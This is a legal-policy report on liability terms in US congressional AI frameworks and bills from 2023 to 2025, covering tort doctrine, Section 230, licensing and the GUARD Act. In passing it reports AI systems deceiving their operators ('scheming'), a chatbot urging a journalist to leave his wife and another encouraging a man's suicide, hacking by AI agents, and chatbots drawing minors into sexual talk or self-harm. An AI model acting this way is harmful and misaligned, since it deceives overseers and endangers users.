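# Liability provisions in US congressional frameworks for advanced AI, 2023 to 2025

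## Liability terms and how a bill moves through Congress

Legal liability is the obligation to answer for harm, usually by compensating the injured person or paying a penalty to the government. Between 2023 and 2025, members of the US Congress put forward several proposals on when companies that build advanced AI systems should be liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a licensing body backed by private lawsuits. A group around Senator Mitt Romney wanted federal oversight of the most extreme risks. Of two later bills, one would create a federal product liability claim, and the other would give immunity to developers who disclose enough about their models. All of these proposals rely on legal ideas much older than computing and on injury law, which Congress has mostly left to the states.

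### Negligence, defects and causation

A tort is a wrongful act or omission that causes harm for which the law gives a remedy. For example, a manufacturer may have committed a tort if its wrongful act or omission caused an electric kettle to tip over and scald the buyer.

She might first sue the maker for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, lists what she would ordinarily have to prove: that the maker owed her a duty, that it breached the duty, that she suffered an injury of a kind the courts recognize, and that the breach caused the injury. Skipping a stability test that the maker's own engineers had recommended could be a breach. But if the maker did everything a careful firm would have done, she loses, however bad the burn. Courts readily hear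 negligence claims over burned skin or a ruined table, but are less willing to hear claims over lost revenue alone.

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. In product liability, the best-known example, the buyer must show that a commercial seller sold her the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. Courts have defended this rule partly on the ground that a business can often absorb or insure against the loss more easily than one customer can. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), the spread of strict liability from the 1960s made it substantially easier to recover damages, and from the 1980s many state legislatures passed reforms that limited recovery again.

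Product liability depends on whether a product is defective, and courts recognize three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plans, such as a cracked handle on one kettle in ten thousand. A design defect is a flaw in the plans themselves, so every kettle has the same problem, such as a base that is too narrow or a lid that falls open when the kettle tilts. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction, for instance on a kettle that spits boiling water when overfilled.

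The term "strict liability" fits manufacturing defects best. In design cases, many courts expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version, such as a kettle with an inexpensive locking lid. Asking whether the maker should have adopted that design is close to asking whether the maker was careful. This overlap with negligence probably matters more for AI than for kettles. Everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same model, so defects in a single unit, like one kettle's cracked handle, are rare, and most claims would have to concern design or warnings. For a design claim in these courts, an injured person would need to know enough about how the model was built to name a safer way of building it.

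Causation has two parts. The first, factual cause, requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defect. If the buyer was falling downstairs with the kettle and would have scalded herself even if the lid had not been defective, the claim fails. The second, proximate cause, excludes remote consequences. If the scald made her miss a flight and she died when a later one crashed, the defect would be a but-for cause of her death. A court would still almost certainly not hold the maker liable for it, because a defendant is typically liable only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated.

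Other people's choices complicate causation further. A hotel might buy the kettles, remove the lid locks to make cleaning easier, and put one in every room. The AI proposals address this by distinguishing the developer, broadly the party that builds a system, from the deployer, the party that uses it, though each bill draws the line differently.

### Who may sue, and under whose law

Legislatures can add duties to those that judges have developed, and they can choose who enforces them. For example, a statute might require every kettle to have a locking lid. If the statute contains a private right of action, a scalded buyer may sue under it. If it does not, only officials can enforce it, although the buyer may still have an ordinary tort claim. A civil penalty is money that the maker owes the government for breaking the statute, even if no one was hurt. It lets officials act before an injury,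 but it does not pay the buyer's medical bills. A safe harbor protects a maker from some or all suits if it meets stated conditions, such as passing a stability test and publishing the results.

The Congressional Research Service notes that tort law is, with a few significant exceptions, state law, and that judges rather than legislators developed most of its principles. A claim over the same product can succeed in one state and fail in another. Congress may change this, but only under a power the Constitution gives it, commonly the power to regulate interstate commerce. That is presumably why the findings in the *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill, refer to harms from AI systems "that affect interstate commerce".

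When Congress legislates, it must also decide how much state law to displace, which lawyers call preemption. Suppose a federal statute requires kettles to switch themselves off when they boil dry. If the statute sets a floor, California may also require a locking lid. If it sets a ceiling, California may not. The AI LEAD Act sets a floor. Ceilings appeal to companies that sell in all fifty states and want one rule. But if a ceiling covers state tort claims and the statute creates no private right of action, a buyer scalded by a kettle could have nobody to sue. The effect depends on drafting, since a federal statute can displace all state law on a subject or only some of it.

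### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230, a federal provision that Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, already blocks many state claims against internet companies. It bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a customer falsely writes in a review on a shopping site that a kettle is safe on a gas stove, and a reader sets fire to his kitchen as a result, the reader may sue the reviewer but generally not the site.

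*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) does not protect a website from liability for content it helped create. The law defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, which can include a website. Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, protected the site's open text box, where users described the roommate they wanted. It did not protect the search and email systems that filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children, because the site itself had built the discrimination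 into them.

When a shopping site's own chatbot tells a customer that a kettle is safe on a stove, the argument against Section 230 protection is that the company's model wrote the sentence. If the claim appears nowhere in the training data, no third party made it. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned this way during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, according to GZERO Media. In his view, generated poetry and polemics go beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", wording that follows the statute's list of what software tools do. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a House member, also thinks chatbot output falls outside it, according to Reason.

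On the other side, some commentators regard a language model as a tool that rearranges what other people supply, both the text it learned from and the user's prompt. Two trial courts have held that Section 230 covers the search terms that a search engine suggests automatically, and a language model also predicts plausible next words. The analogy holds up reasonably well for a tool that returns a near copy of a web page, and much less well for one that writes fresh advice. Scholars cited by the Congressional Research Service accordingly place AI products on a spectrum between retrieval and creation. In *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), the think tank ITIF argued on policy grounds that Congress should expand the provision to AI-generated content, to spare online services an influx of lawsuits. The call for an expansion suggests that the existing text may not cover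 such content.

No court had decided the point by the end of 2023. In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, chief judge of a federal trial court in California, came close to deciding it in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors who had lost money in a penny stock fraud sued over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, alleging that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text. Seeborg accepted that the tool would have written nothing without the scammers' prompts, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta" (much of the opinion is reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). The same day, he protected Meta in a companion case where the plaintiffs complained only that its algorithms had amplified the scammers' advertisements.

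*Bouck* is weak precedent for chatbot cases because Seeborg had to take the allegations as true, the tool wrote advertising copy, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges. In June he dismissed the case because a federal securities statute barred the claims, according to law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Even when Section 230 does not block a claim, the plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

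In October 2025 an expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a chatbot company defending a lawsuit, had not raised the provision, and he took this as a sign that such companies doubt it would work. This is weak evidence, since lawyers leave out arguments for many reasons.

The value of Section 230 also depends on when a company can use it. In August 2026 Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of rulings denying it "immunity". Mike Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, a post on the news site Techdirt, objected that the court had reduced an immunity from being sued to a defense against liability. In his view, Section 230 matters mainly because it ends bad cases as early as possible.

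The effect of a bill that withdraws Section 230 from AI depends on how courts resolve this dispute. The bill would change little if courts settle on the view that a model's output is the company's own speech, but if they settle on the opposite view, most state claims over chatbot text would fail unless Congress passed such a bill.

### From framework to law

A proposal may begin as a framework, which is a published statement of principles with no legal text. For example, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that calls for licensing and private rights of action. A senator can use such a document to gather allies and test reactions, but Congress cannot enact it. Some sponsors next circulate a discussion draft, which is legislative text released for comment. The formal process starts when a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which receives a number beginning with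 H.R. or S.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes what usually happens next. The chamber refers the bill to a committee. The Senate almost always chooses the one committee that handles the bill's main subject, so a bill amending Section 230, which is communications law, goes to the Commerce Committee, and the AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee. The House may divide a bill among several committees. Committees receive far more bills than they can study, and the chair chooses which ones to consider. The committee may hold a hearing with witnesses, but the rules do not require one. The most important step is the markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to report it to the full chamber. Reporting a bill requires a majority, and committees rarely hold a markup when they expect the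 vote to fail.

A reported bill goes onto a calendar, and many bills never leave it. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide what reaches the floor. They can use a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires two-thirds of those voting to pass the bill, or set special terms that let it pass with a simple majority.

The Senate gives each member much more power to delay a bill than the House does. The quickest route is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the chamber to take up a bill or to pass it without a recorded vote. A single objection defeats the request, so an objection is little evidence of how the other 99 senators would vote. A senator who warns the leadership of an objection in advance has placed a "hold". The slower route is cloture, a vote to limit debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and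 usually 60 must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Supporters may need cloture twice, once to bring the bill up and again to finish it. Senate amendments usually don't have to concern the same subject as the bill, so a sponsor can also try to attach the text to another measure that is already moving.

Both chambers must then approve identical text. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

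All of this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. The 118th Congress ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th runs to January 2027. A bill that has not become law by the end of a Congress lapses, even if it has cleared a committee or passed one chamber. Its sponsor may reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bill gets a new number and starts again at referral.

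The main federal proposals date from both before and after January 2025. The earliest, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, would withdraw Section 230 protection where the conduct at issue involves generative AI, according to a summary by Tech Policy Press (*No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act*, 2023).

| Proposal | Date | Sponsors | Form and committee | Liability design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
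| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | June 2023 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Senate bill, Commerce | Withdraws Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI |
| Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | September 2023 | Blumenthal, Hawley | Framework, no referral | Licensing body, plus private rights of action |
| Romney-led framework on extreme AI risks | April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Framework, no referral | Federal oversight of the most powerful models |
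| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | December 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Senate bill | Review of the most powerful models by a new federal office |
| RISE Act | June 2025 | Lummis | Senate bill | Conditional immunity for developers that disclose information about their models |
| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Durbin, Hawley | Senate bill, Judiciary | Federal product liability claim, with both negligence and strict liability |

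## Licensing and private lawsuits in the Hawley–Blumenthal proposals

In 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. In May they held a hearing on AI oversight. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Hawley's office, states that all three witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, agreed that Congress needed to act. A month later the two senators introduced a short bill to remove Section 230 protection from generative AI, and in September they published a framework for a much broader law.

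### The framework of September 2023

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a one-page document from Senator Blumenthal's office, has five headings, beginning with licensing. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. The senators gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as an example of a sophisticated model. They set no threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so a company somewhat behind OpenAI could not tell whether it would need a license.

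To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a license. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture.

The senators used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably. But a company that must register can normally go ahead once it has filed the paperwork, whereas an official can refuse a license. The heading and the conditions suggest that the senators had a true license in mind, but the framework does not specify whether the new body could refuse or revoke one, or what would happen to a company that released a model without one. The senators proposed only "considering" whether state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, should have power to enforce the federal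 rules alongside the new body.

Under its second heading, the framework calls on Congress to ensure that AI companies are liable, through both the oversight body and private rights of action, when their models breach privacy, violate civil rights "or otherwise cause cognizable harms". Unlike the licensing clause, this clause applies to AI companies in general, so a startup too small to need a license could still be sued.

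A harm is "cognizable" if a court will accept it as the basis of a claim. A job applicant whom an AI hiring tool rejects because of her race has suffered a cognizable harm under existing civil rights law. A user who loses his savings on a chatbot's stock tip has a weaker claim because his loss is purely financial, and a right to sue only over harms the law already recognizes would help him little. The senators partly address this in their next sentence, where they ask Congress to ensure that victims can go to court when existing law does not cover new harms. This would include "clarifying that Section 230 does not apply to A.I." The word "clarifying" reflects their view that Section 230 never protected AI companies, a point that courts had not decided. They also wanted Congress to prohibit some harms outright, including sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material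 and election interference.

The third heading, on national security, concerns export controls and has little to do with liability. The fourth, on transparency, would have developers disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and would have the oversight body run a public database that includes serious incidents. The last heading, on consumers and children, would give people control over their personal data, as well as notice and human review when AI makes an important decision about them. It would also set "strict limits" on generative AI involving kids.

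### What the framework leaves open

If a licensed developer's chatbot passed every required test but told a user to mix two cleaning products, and she inhaled the resulting gas, the framework would give her a private right of action. It is hard to predict how her case would go.

The Hawley–Blumenthal framework does not specify the standard of fault. Its accountability clause, read literally, makes a company liable when its model causes harm, which sounds like strict liability. But the framework also mentions promoting "due diligence", which is closer to negligence. Successful tests of its model would probably help a company a great deal under negligence, but much less under strict liability.

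The senators also did not allocate the burden of proof. By default, the user would have to prove every element of her claim, including, in some courts, that a safer design was feasible. The transparency provisions could help her. If the public database showed that the model had given others the same advice, she would have evidence that the developer knew of the danger. But the disclosure provisions would not require the developer to prove its model was safe.

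The framework also does not specify damages. A statute can provide for compensation, punitive damages, a fixed minimum sum or attorney's fees, and these choices often determine whether anyone sues. If a user's medical bills came to $4,000, few lawyers would take her case against a large AI company unless the statute required the loser to pay their fees.

The most consequential gap may be that the one-page framework does not say how a license would affect private lawsuits. Congress could make the license a complete defense, so that the oversight body's approval replaced a jury's judgment. It could let juries weigh the license as evidence of care, which is roughly how American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation. Or it could make the license irrelevant to private suits. The senators listed enforcement by the oversight body "and" private suits as parallel routes, which suggests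 that they did not intend a license to block a claim. But the word "and" is thin evidence, and developers' lobbyists would have good reason to ask for the complete defense.

### Why removing an immunity creates no claim

The June 2023 bill, S. 1993, already addressed the framework's Section 230 clause. Its operative text is one sentence and a definition. Under the bill, Section 230 would no longer "impair or limit" any civil claim or criminal charge "brought under Federal or State law" against the provider of an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. In criminal cases, the change would mostly affect state charges, because Section 230 has never restricted federal criminal law.

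S. 1993 creates no right to sue because it applies to claims "brought under Federal or State law", meaning claims that other law already provides. It sets no duty for AI developers, defines no defect and provides no damages. Its only effect would be to stop a company from using Section 230 as a defense against those claims.

In a Senate speech, Hawley gave the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling a married journalist that he was not in love with his wife and should leave her. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* asked what legal claim the journalist could have had. It is hard to think of one, since unwelcome advice about a marriage is not generally a tort. Even with S. 1993 in force, he would have nothing to sue over.

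In the second, a man killed himself after a chatbot asked him why he had not done it sooner. His family might have a negligence or product liability claim under state law, and S. 1993 would let that claim proceed if a court thought that Section 230 covered the chatbot's words. The family would still have to prove the claim, including that the conversation caused his death, which Techdirt considered "a huge leap". The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes.

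Hawley's office said the bill would "empower Americans harmed by generative AI models to sue AI companies", which goes further than the text. The bill would help only people who have a good claim under other law but would lose it to Section 230 without the bill.

### Objections to the bill's breadth

On December 11, 2023, ten organizations wrote to Senate leaders to oppose S. 1993. They ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The think tank TechFreedom organized the letter, and its post *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User-Generated Content at Risk* lists further signatories.

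The *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), published by the R Street Institute, objects first to the bill's definition, which covers any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from a person's prompts or data. The letter argues that this includes autocomplete, autocorrect and perhaps spellcheckers. Because the list is joined with "and", a defendant could argue that a tool producing only text falls outside the definition. However, the same argument would exempt text-only chatbots, which are plainly one of the sponsors' targets, so a court might well reject it.

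Their second objection is to the word "involves". Many courts now apply the material contribution test, but S. 1993 would withdraw protection whenever generative AI formed part of the conduct, even if the AI had nothing to do with the illegality. In the letter's example, a musician writes libelous lyrics and uses a platform's AI tool to sing them. The platform would lose its immunity because its tool produced the vocals, even though the libel came entirely from the musician.

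The signatories conclude from this that a website offering any such tool could become liable for almost everything its users post. That seems too strong. If a user types a libel by hand on a site that also has an image generator, the conduct underlying the claim is the hosting of the post, which does not seem to involve the image generator. The argument is better where a site uses a large language model to recommend or moderate posts, because the model then takes part in the decision the plaintiff is challenging. OpenAI, for instance, used GPT-4 to help revise its own content policies.

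The bill would leave such a site one defense, the part of Section 230 that protects services that voluntarily remove objectionable material "in good faith". According to the signatories, judges now dismiss most lawsuits over moderation early, under the broader immunity that S. 1993 would withdraw. Good faith depends on facts, so a site relying on it would usually have to go through discovery, the costly exchange of evidence before trial. The signatories also doubted that anyone could prove that a machine acted in good faith. A plaintiff with a weak case could allege that generative AI was somehow involved and then press for a settlement. This objection applies even if courts eventually read the bill narrowly, because the site would already have paid its legal fees.

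The signatories had two further complaints:

- S. 1993 would let states apply their own laws to online speech. A Texas bill of March 2023 would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion-inducing drugs. Section 230 would have blocked its use against websites, but S. 1993 would have removed that barrier for services offering generative AI.
- Section 230 protects users as well as services, and S. 1993 withdraws it only from services. If the provision covers AI output at all, someone who manipulated ChatGPT into defaming a neighbor might be immune when he reposted the text, while OpenAI faced the lawsuit.

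The complaint about users could be fixed with a few more words, but the one about state law is harder to fix. Injury law is mostly state law, so a bill that kept Section 230 immunity from state claims would do almost nothing for the people Hawley wanted to help. Congress would have to choose which state claims to allow, for example by listing physical injury, fraud and defamation.

Techdirt made a related objection to Hawley's statement that technology companies are "absolutely immune" for whatever they do. It argued that they are already liable for content they create, and that S. 1993 would give a company that uses AI less protection than others when it hosts someone else's speech. Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, also runs the Copia Institute, one of the signatories.

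Hawley replied that the bill was modest. "It doesn't contain regulation," he told the Senate. "It doesn't contain new standards for this and that." He said it would only let parents go to court on the same terms as anyone suing another kind of company. Blumenthal argued from incentives, saying that AI companies should take responsibility for business decisions "without any Section 230 legal shield". Hawley was right that the bill sets no new standards, but this does not answer the objection about the musician, whose platform would lose an immunity it had for a reason unrelated to AI. The sponsors could have answered it by limiting the bill to cases in which the AI itself contributed to the illegality. Judge Seeborg later drew a similar line in the Meta advertising cases without a new statute.

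Senator Ted Cruz blocked Hawley's request to pass the bill by unanimous consent two days after the letter, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Three bills in 2025

In 2025 the two senators introduced separate bills on other parts of their framework: the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) in July, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September, and the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, or GUARD Act, in October. None of them includes the framework's general right to sue over "cognizable harms". Hawley took up that idea with Senator Dick Durbin in the AI LEAD Act.

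| Bill | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) | The individual whose data the defendant used | Damages of at least $1,000, punitive damages, injunction, attorney's fees |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | No enforcer named; the Energy Department runs the program | Fine of at least $1,000,000 a day |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062), as a committee amended it in 2026 | US Attorney General; state attorneys general for injunctions only | Civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, injunction, restitution; criminal fine of up to $250,000 per offense |

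### Evaluation before deployment

The Risk Evaluation Act is the closest of the three to the licensing scheme. It would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program to estimate the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of human control, an adversary turning the system into a weapon, or "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who run it.

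Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). These duties would begin early because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer. A company that refused to give the department a large model's weights would owe the daily fine, which comes to at least $365 million a year, even if it kept the model in-house.

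The bill also forbids anyone to deploy a covered system, including by releasing it as open source, unless they are complying with those duties. This resembles a license, but the developer only has to participate and supply the information. The text sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to reject a model. A developer that had cooperated could apparently still release a system that performed alarmingly in the tests.

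The bill addresses licensing only by requiring the Secretary to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing requirements. The department would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *Review* (2025), a post on the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, points out that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but considers the compulsory disclosure and the fine "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow. The lack of regulatory oversight is clear from the bill's text, but the claim that the scheme would grow is a prediction about future Congresses.

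The bill does very little directly for injured people. It contains no private right of action and gives state attorneys general no role. Violators "shall be fined", but the bill does not name the official who would bring the case, though presumably the Justice Department would. It has no provision displacing state law, so ordinary tort claims would continue. The bill might help some of those claims, because the Energy Department must give each developer a formal report on the risks it finds, and a plaintiff who obtained the report could use it to prove that the developer knew of a danger. However, much of the testing would be classified, and the bill has no rule on whether a plaintiff could see the results.

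In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited recent hacking by swarms of AI agents in their letter and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Democrat Chris Murphy. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the act would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This is a fault standard, which the 2023 framework lacked.

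### A federal tort over personal data

When the data bill came out in July 2025, Axios (2025) reported that regulating AI itself seemed "like a distant goal" and that members of Congress were looking at data and copyright instead. The bill specifies most of what the framework left open, but only for one kind of harm.

Under the bill, anyone who uses, collects, sells or otherwise exploits a person's "covered data" without express prior consent would be liable to that person. Covered data includes information that could reasonably be linked to an individual, such as browsing history, and any copyrighted work the individual created, registered or not. Exploiting the data includes training a commercial generative AI system on it and generating content that imitates it. This is a form of strict liability, so a novelist whose books a company had used for training without consent could sue without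 proving that the company was careless. The bill has no exception for fair use, the copyright doctrine that allows some uses without permission.

Consent would be an affirmative defense, so the company would have to prove it. The company could not rely on consent obtained by deception, or on consent it required as a condition of service if the data covered went beyond what the service reasonably needs. If it shared the data, it would have had to name each recipient in a notice separate from its privacy policy, and a hyperlink would not be enough. The drafting is slightly untidy because the plaintiff's claim is also defined as one over use "without" consent, but the separate defense indicates that the sponsors wanted the company to bear the burden of proof.

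A successful plaintiff would recover the largest of her actual damages, three times the profits the defendant made from her data, or $1,000, and could also receive punitive damages. The profit an AI company made from a single novel among millions of documents would usually be very hard to calculate, so the $1,000 minimum would probably determine most awards. If a company trained a model on the work of a million people without consent, their combined minimum damages would be $1 billion. The bill makes awards on this scale possible in practice by voiding agreements, made before a dispute arises, to use private arbitration or to give up class actions.

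The bill names no public enforcer. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, a release from Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal argued that consumers need legal tools of their own, "not relying on government enforcement alone". The bill would leave in place state laws that give people greater protection.

Despite its title, the bill reaches well beyond AI. Its definition of exploiting data includes AI training as only one example, and its liability clause covers "any person". An online shop that recorded a visitor's IP address and purchases without first getting her express consent would also seem to owe her $1,000. The bill sets out its remedies with some care, but it has much the same problem of breadth as S. 1993.

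### Chatbots and minors

The GUARD Act builds on the framework's language about strict limits on generative AI for children. The Judiciary Committee substantially rewrote it before approving it unanimously in April 2026, making it the only one of the three bills that a committee has amended.

Both versions would require companies to verify users' ages and bar anyone under 18 from "AI companions", broadly chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human and could not present themselves as licensed professionals such as therapists. The bill also creates crimes, which in the amended text include making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence.

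The committee raised the maximum penalties from $100,000 to $250,000 but narrowed much of the rest of the bill. The amended bill requires an account and an age check only for companion chatbots, not for every chatbot as the original did. It also limits the offenses to making a dangerous chatbot publicly available, whereas the original covered anyone who would "design, develop, or make available" one. As a result, a developer that licensed its model to another company, which then offered a chatbot to teenagers, would have a much better chance of escaping prosecution. The committee also removed the US Attorney General's power to issue subpoenas under the bill.

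Families could not sue under the GUARD Act. The US Attorney General could seek restitution, which might return some money to users, but a state attorney general could only ask a court to stop the violation. The bill leaves in place state laws that are at least as protective, so parents could still bring ordinary tort claims. In many states, they could use a violation of the federal requirements as evidence of negligence.

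Critics have focused on the GUARD Act's definitions. EFF objected that the original definitions were unconstitutionally overbroad and would cover search summaries and general assistants such as ChatGPT. The committee's changes partly addressed this objection, but ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) still describes the bill as a ban that keeps minors from useful AI tutors and coaches and gives parents no say.

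Sameer Hinduja, who studies teenagers' use of chatbots, takes a position between the sponsors and these critics. His *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (2026) supports liability for systems that lead minors into sexual conversation or self-harm, and calls for separate rules for companion apps. He argues that the bill fails to distinguish those apps from general assistants. The amended definition includes a chatbot that, while simulating an emotional interaction, "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". If a 16-year-old tells a homework assistant that she is terrified of failing an exam and it responds with sympathy, the company could reasonably worry that the assistant counts as an AI companion.

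## Oversight of extreme risks in the Romney-led framework

In April 2024 a second group of senators proposed a federal license for the most powerful AI models. Unlike the first group's proposal, theirs gave lawsuits no role. The group consisted of Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. They wanted to keep AI from helping anyone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

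*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), a release from King's office, includes the letter in which the four made their case to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but worried that a single tool would gather it for people with no expertise. They also mentioned disinformation, fraud, bias and privacy, but left those to other bills and described their own proposal as "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks. The framework therefore probably lacks a liability clause because its subject is narrow, not because the four opposed lawsuits.

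### The duties and the license

The senators' *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, covers only models that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A specialized biology model trained with a tenth of that computing power would fall outside the framework, however dangerous it was. The senators took the computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and wanted it reviewed regularly.

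The framework would require companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI to report big purchases to an oversight body and verify their customers' identities, especially those of foreign customers. A developer would have to notify the same body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks, and follow cybersecurity standards to protect the model from theft and leaks.

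A developer would need a license before releasing a model. The evaluators could consider only whether the developer's safeguards against the four risks were sufficient, so they could not refuse a license because a model was biased or gave poor medical advice. Licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, which lets anyone download it, while a developer could offer a riskier one only to vetted customers or a limited part of the public.

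The senators left open who would run the system and listed four options:

- a new interagency body, modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks
- the Commerce Department, which houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the bureau that handles export controls
- the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information
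- a new agency

The framework contains no right to sue and does not mention fines or criminal offenses. The license is the only means of enforcement, since a developer could not lawfully release its model or earn money from it without one. The senators did not specify what would happen to a company that released a model without a license.

If a licensed model helped a man make a toxin and he killed a woman with it, her family would have no claim under the framework. They could still sue the developer for negligence under state law, but the developer would argue that the poisoner's crime was the real cause of her death. Courts often accept that argument unless the crime was foreseeable. The framework might help the family show that it was, because it would have required the developer to plan for this kind of crime. But the developer could reply that federal experts had found its safeguards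 sufficient.

### The bill of December 2024

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill based on the framework, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It adds radiological threats, such as dirty bombs, to the list of risks and chooses the Commerce Department to oversee them. A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience would lead a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee. The bill authorizes $50 million for the office.

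The sponsors replaced the license with a power to prohibit deployment. The office would first set a baseline for how far a person could get toward a weapon or a cyberattack without a covered model, then design a test of how much a model adds to that risk. The developer would run the test and submit the results with written notice that it planned to deploy the model. The Under Secretary could then choose to review the model for up to 90 days. If the review showed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment. The developer would receive an explanation and could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

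In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Hassan's office, the sponsors call the bill's approach "a presumption of approval", meaning that a developer could go ahead if the oversight office did nothing. Under the April framework, the developer could not have put the model on the market without the oversight body's approval.

The bill does not clearly require the developer to wait out the 90 days. It requires a test and a notice from anyone seeking to deploy a model, and it forbids deploying a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited. A developer could argue that it may release the model after the test and notice but before any prohibition. The Secretary could probably close this gap by using the bill's power to issue regulations on timing.

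The penalties are specific:

| Conduct | Sanction | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any requirement of the act or its regulations | Fine of up to $1,000,000 a day | Under Secretary |
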